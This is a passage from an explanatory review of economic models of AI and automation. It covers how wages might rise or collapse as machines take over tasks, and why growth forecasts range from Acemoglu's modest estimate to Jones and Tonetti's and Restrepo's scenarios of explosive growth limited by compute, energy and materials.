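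They also simulate economies in which task difficulty has an upper limit, so machines can eventually do every task. If machines reach that limit after 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before then. If they reach it after five years, wages collapse after about three. In a fourth simulation, a burst of automation leaves a long tail of difficult tasks. Wages also collapse, but they start growing again around year nine, when enough capital has accumulated to make labour scarce. A fall in wages caused by AI could therefore be temporary or permanent, and economists couldn't tell which from the fall alone.

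### Wages capped by the cost of compute

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) starts from AGI, which he defines as knowing how to do all valuable work with a finite amount of compute, and assumes that the supply of compute grows without limit. He divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as growing food and producing energy, has to expand for output to keep growing, or else its price rises without limit. Supplementary work can stay fixed while the economy grows, and its price need not rise without limit. He suggests crafts, hospitality and possibly academic economics as examples of supplementary work.

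The economy eventually uses compute for all the bottleneck work, because the supply of people is fixed. If only people did a certain kind of bottleneck work, it would hold back everything else, and some compute would be worth more there than elsewhere. The textbook theory of trade between countries might suggest instead that people should specialize in some of this work.

When all work is a bottleneck, output becomes

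Y = A · (Q + H)

where Q is the stock of compute, H is the compute it would take to replace all the workers, and A is the output that one more unit of compute adds. A worker whose job would take α units of compute to replicate saves the economy exactly that much, and so earns A·α. This is Y = K + L again, with compute in place of capital. Workers still earn something, because compute has other uses, but their pay no longer grows as compute accumulates. The labour share is H/(Q + H), which tends to zero as Q grows.

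That limit may be a long way off. The chapter puts current computing capacity at 10^21 operations a second and a human brain at 10^15 or more. At 10^15, eight billion brains have about 8,000 times the capacity of today's computers. The comparison is crude, since an AI may need far more or far less compute than a brain to do the same work, but it shows that a labour share near zero requires far more compute as well as capable AI.

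Supplementary work may stay with people. Fortune (2026) reported Restrepo as arguing that most human work won't be automated because it isn't important enough, but the chapter calls this only an "intriguing possibility". The chapter also shows that such work doesn't make wages grow. If a supplementary job paid more than the cost of the compute needed to do it, firms would automate it, so the cap on wages applies there too. The production function used so far has no supplementary work. For any value of σ, if the amount of one task stays fixed while output grows without limit, an extra unit of that task becomes ever more valuable, which makes the task a bottleneck.

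### Better off than when?

Restrepo nevertheless proves that total wages after AGI are at least as high as before it. He imagines moving 1% of workers, with a representative mix of skills, to a zone without AI, where they produce things the way people did before AGI. With constant returns to scale, they would earn their old wages. The rest of the economy would lose what they had been adding to output, which in a competitive market equals their current pay. A competitive economy already maximizes output, so the move can't raise total output. Their current pay must therefore be at least as high as their old pay.

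This is consistent with the collapse of wages in the table. In Restrepo's proof, the economy before AGI has no compute and can't automate anything, which corresponds to the first row of the table, where the wage is 1. The wage is 1 again at full automation, so the theorem holds, but it doesn't rule out a fall from the wage of 83 in between. Workers who leave for the zone can take their skills with them, but unless they own machines, they can't recreate an economy in which machines do 80% of the work.

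Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) object on these grounds in *Discussion*, a published reply to the chapter. Today's workers start from partial automation, and it is unclear whether going from there to full automation would benefit them. Korinek and Suh's calibration starts with machines doing 61% of tasks and a labour share of 66%, like a modern economy. Its formulas imply that the wage falls by nearly two thirds, from 1.40 at the start to 0.50 at full automation, which is also the wage with no machines. Technological progress in other areas could offset the fall, but automation alone would not.

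The final wage can be higher than the wage without machines if some tasks take much more compute than others. Suppose that σ = 1, people are equally good at everything, and machines need one unit of compute for half the tasks and four for the other half. People all move to the half that needs more compute, and the wage is 2, compared with 1 without machines. Making machines half as good at everything would not raise the wage further, because the goods that workers buy would then take twice as much compute to produce.

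The proof also requires compute and labour to be the only scarce inputs. If production needs land too, producers in the AI-free zone have to outbid those in the AI economy for it. Suppose land receives 10% of income and its supply is fixed at 1, so that output under full automation is (K + L)^0.9. With 1,000 units of capital and one unit of labour, the wage is 0.45, half of the 0.9 that workers would earn without machines. Korinek and Suh find that with such a fixed input, wages eventually fall to the return on capital even if task complexity has no upper limit, provided that the share of tasks left to people keeps shrinking towards zero.

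Restrepo replies that AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy, and that wages and land rents together would still rise. In the example, their sum rises from 1 to about 50, but nearly all of it is rent, so the increase helps only workers who own land.

### Work that people want people to do

All of this assumes that a machine with enough compute can replace anyone, but some customers may want a person whatever the machine can do. Restrepo argues that such a preference just means that replacing the person takes a lot of compute. He imagines an AI therapist that knows the patient perfectly, never gets tired and is available at any hour, and asks whether anyone would still insist on a human. Thompson and colleagues reply that people watch sport because of the human struggle in it, so it is hard to say how much compute would be equivalent to an athlete.

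Even a small amount of such work could raise wages enormously. Suppose people always spend 1% of their income on tasks that only humans can do, so that a stays at 0.99. With 1,000 units of capital, the wage is 9.9. It passes the earlier peak of 83 when capital reaches about 8,600, and with a million units of capital it is about 9,200. Under full automation, the wage would be 1 at each of these levels of capital. Human services can therefore sustain wages only if people keep spending a steady share of their growing income on them. If people want only a fixed number of concerts and haircuts at a price that stops rising, this work is supplementary and wages stop rising too.

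The models don't determine which of these is more likely, which is an empirical question. Thompson and colleagues note that as people get richer, they spend a larger share of their income on services like health care, education and entertainment. Restrepo's assumption of constant returns rules out this pattern. If people want humans to provide these services, the shift in spending would help wages.

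Society could also reserve work for people by law or custom. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. Enough of them would keep labour scarce and wages growing. But the arrangement might not last, because if AI judges were demonstrably fairer than human ones, it would be hard to justify leaving decisions to humans. Reserving work also reduces output. In Korinek and Suh's model, when a government slows automation to maximize wage growth, the economy loses little output at first but eventually gives up almost all it could have had.

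### How wages get there

The path of wages also depends on what holds automation back. In Restrepo's compute-limited transition, AI can already do the work, but compute is scarce, so each task moves to machines only when compute becomes cheap enough. Total wages rise smoothly. Pay for a particular skill dips while machines take over one of its tasks, then recovers as workers move to other tasks. Machines take over the last task only when the wage has already reached the cost of the compute that could replace the workers, so pay doesn't drop suddenly.

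In the algorithm-limited transition, compute is plentiful, so firms automate a task as soon as AI can do it. Workers whose tasks are still out of AI's reach earn a large premium because the rest of production depends on their work, and they lose it at once when AI learns the last of those tasks. The table with 1,000 units of capital shows this case. The wage of 83 is high because machines are plentiful but none can do the remaining fifth of tasks. If machines could have done every task from the outset, the wage would have stayed at 1 as capital grew from nothing to 1,000.

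Workers who earn a high wage for a scarce skill can therefore have a lot to lose. Total wages always rise in the compute-limited case, but in the algorithm-limited case they can jump up or down during the transition.

In real economies, capabilities will probably limit the automation of some tasks and compute will limit others, as Thompson and colleagues expect. Korinek and Suh show how a compute limit can follow a capability limit when compute is specific to the tasks it was built for. If AI suddenly becomes able to do a large group of tasks before anyone has built the compute to run it, people keep doing the work at first. As compute accumulates, it competes with them directly and wages fall. Once it has replaced everyone in those tasks, more compute raises output without displacing anyone else, and wages recover, provided workers have other tasks to move to.

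## Growth when AI does most or all tasks

Economists have used task models to predict both that AI will add less than a tenth of a percentage point a year to growth and that it could make incomes infinite within a few decades. These forecasts differ mostly because economists make different assumptions about how many tasks AI takes over, how strongly tasks complement one another, and what stays scarce once AI can do the work.

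### Multiplying tasks by savings

The best-known low forecast comes from Acemoglu (2024), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*. It covers ten years and concerns total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of capital and labour. The calculation is a single multiplication:

productivity gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saved on each

Acemoglu assumed that about 20% of US work, by value, is exposed to AI and that using AI would be profitable in about 23% of those cases, which leaves 4.6% of tasks. In early experiments AI saved 27% of labour costs, and labour makes up about 57% of the cost of such tasks, so the average saving is around 15%. Multiplying that saving by the share of tasks gives the ceiling in the draft's abstract, 0.71% over ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) quotes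 the abstract. Acemoglu then lowered the figure because the early experiments had used tasks that are easy for AI to learn. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, still gives Acemoglu's estimate as roughly 0.55% for the decade.

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of these inputs and, as Jones and Tonetti report, got 0.7 points a year, about ten times as much. The same formula would give 7% over a decade without extreme assumptions, for example if AI affected 30% of tasks and saved 23% on each.

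The share of tasks now looks like the weaker of Acemoglu's two inputs. In Fortune (2024), Acemoglu left out jobs that deal with the physical world or have a central social element, and said that helping doctors would take more reliable AI, "not gimmicks such as large language models that can write Shakespearean sonnets". The mathematical proofs described in the previous section make that description hard to defend. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers judge AI's output on thousands of text-based tasks. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the success rate rose from roughly 60% in mid-2024 to above 70% by the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, the success rate will reach 88–97% for most text-based tasks by 2030. These rates measure whether AI's work is minimally acceptable, but Acemoglu's 4.6% also depends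 on what firms find worth paying for.

Anthropic's estimate of January 2026 leaves out that last step because it assumes that people who already use its model Claude for a task find it worthwhile. *AI Economics* (2026), which compares the two methods, reports that Anthropic arrived at 1.8 points a year, or 0.7–1.2 after allowing for failures and for bottlenecks elsewhere in a job. This probably overstates the saving on a typical task, since people presumably bring Claude the tasks where it helps most. Aggregate data may eventually settle the question. The economist Alex Imas keeps a running review of the evidence, *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* In March 2026, after a large upward revision to US productivity figures, Imas changed the review's conclusion and now sees signs of AI in those figures.

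None of these numbers applies to AI that does every task, because the formula works only for small changes. If AI cut the cost of everything by half, the economy could produce twice as much, a gain of 100%, but the formula gives 50%. If costs fell by 90%, output would rise tenfold, a gain of 900%, but the formula gives 90%. It can never give more than 100%. It also holds each task's share of total cost fixed, but those shares change a great deal when some tasks become nearly free and others don't.

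### The tasks that are left

To see what happens with large changes, take σ = 0.5 and let machines produce unlimited amounts of a share a of the tasks. The production function from the first section becomes

Y = 1 / ∫ (1/y(i)) di

Where y(i) is unlimited, 1/y(i) is zero, so the automated tasks drop out. The L workers spread themselves over the remaining 1−a of the tasks, and each of those gets L/(1−a). The integral is therefore (1−a)²/L, which gives

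Y = L / (1−a)²

The gain comes partly from removing bottlenecks and partly from moving people into those that remain. If the displaced workers stayed idle, output would be only L/(1−a). The table gives output as a multiple of what people produce without machines, and also shows the same calculation for σ = 0.3.

| Share of tasks with unlimited output | σ = 0.5, workers move | σ = 0.5, workers idle | σ = 0.3, workers move | σ = 0.3, workers idle |
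|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 2 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| 90% | 100 | 10 | 27 | 2.7 |
| 99% | 10,000 | 100 | 720 | 7.2 |

Unlimited machine output in 99% of tasks still leaves total output finite. It grows without limit only as the last tasks go.

Some widely quoted figures belong in the "idle" columns. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if a set of tasks with share s of total cost became unlimited and nothing else changed, output would rise by a factor of

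(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software is about 2% of US GDP, so at σ = 0.5 unlimited free software would add about 2%. If AI did half of all paid work, roughly a third of GDP, then at σ = 0.3 output would rise by about 19% (their March 2026 version gives 18%). This relies on the strong assumption that nothing else changes, which means that the people who used to do that work now produce nothing. If they and their equipment were equally useful in the remaining tasks, the gain would be about 78%. An accountant can't become an electrician immediately, so the actual gain is probably between 19% and 78%, and closer to 78% the longer people have to retrain.

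The elasticity matters even more. At 0.8, the value Acemoglu and Restrepo used when they measured displacement and reinstatement, Jones and Tonetti's formula turns the 19% into a fivefold increase. At 0.2, AI would have to take over half of all inputs to add 19%, the figure Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports from a later essay by Jones.

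Jones and Tonetti give two arguments for a low σ. First, estimates of how easily firms substitute capital for labour mostly fall below 1. One survey they cite arrives at 0.3, and two recent papers at 0.4–0.5 and 0.5–0.7. These estimates are an upper bound on σ, because firms can respond to a price change by moving tasks between people and machines as well as by changing the mix of tasks. Second, a chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as one in the 1970s, yet the share of US business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If tasks were easy to substitute for one another, the economy would have shifted towards whatever computers do cheaply, and their share would have risen.

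The computer evidence is persuasive for the tasks that computers have done so far, but we can't use it to predict how many new tasks will move to them. A large enough move would raise computers' share even with σ at 0.3. The formula also assumes that the elasticity σ stays constant as part of the economy becomes thousands of times cheaper, and no one has observed σ over such a large change.

### Seventy years of automation as a guide

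In the same example, if machines with unlimited output take over a fraction x of the remaining human tasks each year, output grows at a rate of x/(1−σ). With x at 2%, that is 4% a year for σ = 0.5 and 2.9% for σ = 0.3. Growth stays steady as long as x does, however few human tasks remain, and speeds up only if x rises. If the last 5% of tasks can never be automated, output rises enormously until only those tasks are left, and then growth drops to the rate at which people improve at them.

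To estimate x for the United States, Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list tasks that each sector has needed since 1950 and that people could in principle do, and to rate how automated each task was in each decade. Across private business, the automated share rises from about a third in 1950 to 81% in 2023. On average, 1.7% of the remaining human tasks were automated each year.

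The rest is accounting, with σ at 0.3. Concentrating the same workers on fewer tasks should have raised labour's effective productivity by 1.7%/0.7, or 2.4% a year. The official data imply that it rose by 2.3%. So almost nothing is left over for people getting better at individual tasks, or for any other source of growth. Total factor productivity nevertheless rose by 1.2% a year, and machines have to account for it. Given capital's 35% share of income, their productivity in automated tasks must have grown at least 3.6 points a year faster than people's. ("At least" relies on an assumption that the tasks firms automate use no less labour than the average human task.)

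Firms automate a task once a machine can do it at the same cost as a person, so the gain comes only afterwards, as the machine improves and the person would not have. Jones and Tonetti therefore ask what would have happened if machines had kept improving at the same speed but had taken on no new tasks after 1950. The tasks machines already did would have become so cheap that capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero, and further improvements would hardly have raised productivity. They calculate that productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would have been 87% lower.

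That number is uncertain. According to *Past Automation and Future AI*, Balsinde's summary of a talk, the two economists still put automation's contribution at around half in February 2026. The lost growth is 57% with σ at 0.1 and 134% with σ at 0.5, and a loss above 100% means that productivity would have fallen. If the true automation rate was half of what ChatGPT reported, the gap between machines and people shrinks from 3.6 points to 0.1, and the paper gives no figure for lost growth. The finding that growth needs machines to keep taking on new tasks follows from complementarity, but the estimated size of the effect depends on ChatGPT's judgement of economic history.

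Jones and Tonetti then simulate a future in which output funds research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks, which raises output again. In one simulation, machines keep improving at the pace of the whole private business sector. Growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075, and people in 2060 are 13% richer than if it had stayed at 2%. In the other, machines everywhere improve as fast as in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth then approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite around 2060 unless some essential tasks always need a person. A newer run in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026), slides from a talk on 1 May 2026, shows slightly faster growth, with 2.6% growth and a 15% income gain in the slow case and 13% growth by 2040 in the fast one.

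Even the slow case eventually departs from "business as usual". Its feedback loop has a strength of 0.95, where 1 means explosive growth. With population growing at 1% a year, long-run growth is 0.95 × 1%/(1 − 0.95), or 19% a year. At a strength of 0.90, it would be 9%. But the economy takes a very long time to reach its long-run rate, and for the first 75 years it makes no visible difference whether machines eventually do every task or leave 3% to people forever.

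Critics mostly accept the model but reject the speed of growth it implies. The data end between 2017 and 2023, before AI could have had much effect on them. The blog Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, because general-purpose robots would arrive around 2030, and argues that the elasticity stops mattering once the bottlenecks no longer involve human labour. This last point also holds in the model, where the human bottleneck disappears at any σ when a reaches 1. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, adds that the model spreads new ideas evenly over all tasks, whereas companies would aim their research at the tasks holding them back. The model also has no separate loop in which AI improves AI. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes another model, by Davidson and colleagues, in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation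 advances quickly enough.

The historical x is clearly no upper limit on how fast AI can learn to do tasks. In the study by Mertens and colleagues, AI's failure rate fell from about 40% to under 30% in fifteen months, which is more than 20% a year. Jones and Tonetti's fast simulation starts with machines taking over about 4% of the remaining human tasks a year. The two rates measure different things, since a model that can draft a contract hasn't replaced a lawyer, and the study covers only text-based work. The fast simulation is also hardly a cautious account of the present, since it starts with growth already at 4.2%, about twice the historical average. The disagreement over how much faster x could be is mainly about physical and social work. Jones and Tonetti expect people to be rewiring old buildings and running kindergartens for at least several decades, while Bayesian Investor expects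 people to do such work only until about 2030 wherever growth depends on it.

### Growth at the speed of compute

Restrepo's AGI model covers the case where those human bottlenecks no longer exist. In the equation Y = A·(Q + H) from the previous section, the stock of compute Q eventually becomes far larger than the human contribution H. Doubling compute then doubles output, so output grows at g_Q, the growth rate of compute, even without any other kind of progress.

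If AI also does the science, Restrepo finds that growth is higher:

g_Y = g_Q · (1 + 1/β)

β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances. Each further 1% of technological progress takes β percent more research effort. Research effort grows with compute, at rate g_Q, so technology grows at g_Q/β. Output grows at the sum of these two rates. If compute grows by 20% a year and β is 2, technology grows by 10% and output by 30%.

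Restrepo concludes that AGI needn't cause a growth explosion, because an explosion would require compute to grow explosively. This conclusion depends on treating g_Q, the growth rate of compute, as a constant set outside the model. But in an economy that runs on compute, the money for new data centres comes out of output. Suppose compute that costs $1 produces $1 of output a year, the economy invests 30% of output in more compute, and 10% of compute wears out each year. Compute then grows by 20% a year. If AI science doubles what each dollar of compute produces, the growth rate rises to 50%, and it keeps rising as long as AI science keeps increasing output per dollar of compute. The same production function can therefore give steady or explosive growth, depending on whether compute responds to output.

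Actual compute is growing far faster than 20% a year. By the estimates Restrepo uses, the world's computing capacity has grown about a thousandfold since 2007, or roughly 50% a year, and the part used for AI has been more than doubling each year. Output isn't growing as fast because compute does only a small part of today's work. The current pace also relies partly on companies spending a rising share of income on chips, which can't go on forever. Thompson and colleagues expect chips to improve more slowly. For ordinary microprocessors, the yearly gain in performance per dollar fell from 48% in 1994–2004 to 8% in 2008–2013. Gains in specialized AI chips have lasted longer, but these chips face the same physical limits. In the example, if these gains ended, growth would stay at a constant rate, and only cheaper or more productive compute would raise it.

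Even when compute is plentiful, it can cost more than the people it would replace. Thompson and colleagues cite an analysis of jobs that computer vision can already do, which found that employing people would remain cheaper for decades even if AI's costs halved every year. *AI and Scale* (2026) uses newer estimates of falling compute prices and projects much faster automation. In its model, firms with 60% of employment will have automated with computer vision by 2035. These are only 23% of firms, because training a system is a fixed cost that large firms can spread over more work, so cost delays automation mainly at small firms in this model.

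Physical work is a more serious obstacle to Restrepo's result. The model assumes that computers can control machines to do it, and where necessary counts Q as a bundle of compute and energy. If the bundle needs both in fixed proportions, it grows only as fast as the slower of the two, and the number of power plants is not doubling every year. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) considers an essential physical task that machines can never do. If physical work accounts for half of production and σ is 1, output growth is the average of the growth rates of compute and people's physical output. If compute grows at 20% and people's physical output at 1%, output grows at 10.5%. If σ is below 1, growth eventually falls to 1%.

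If AI can do physical work but needs a lot of compute for it, the delay depends heavily on g_Q. In Bara's numerical example, compute grows by 22% a year and machines take over physical work after 92 years. But the example has only half a million full-time workers, and it treats an estimate of the world's computing capacity per second as if it were capacity per year. Bara assumes that an hour of physical work takes 10^21 operations and that all of today's AI compute can perform 10^22 operations a second. On those assumptions, replacing three billion people who each work 2,000 hours a year would take about 19,000 times today's capacity. Compute would reach that level in about 50 years if it grew by 22% a year, or in about 14 years if it doubled every year, though the robots would also have to be built.

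Materials and land could limit growth even if human labour no longer does. Thompson and colleagues give rare earth minerals as an example, and point out that Restrepo's result holds only if AI can replace materials, space and energy as well as labour. How much this matters again depends on σ. Suppose a material in fixed supply makes up 10% of costs and everything else can grow without limit. With σ = 1, output keeps growing at nine tenths of the rate of compute. With σ = 0.5, output can rise at most tenfold, and with σ = 0.3 less than threefold, unless AI finds more of the material or a way to do without it.
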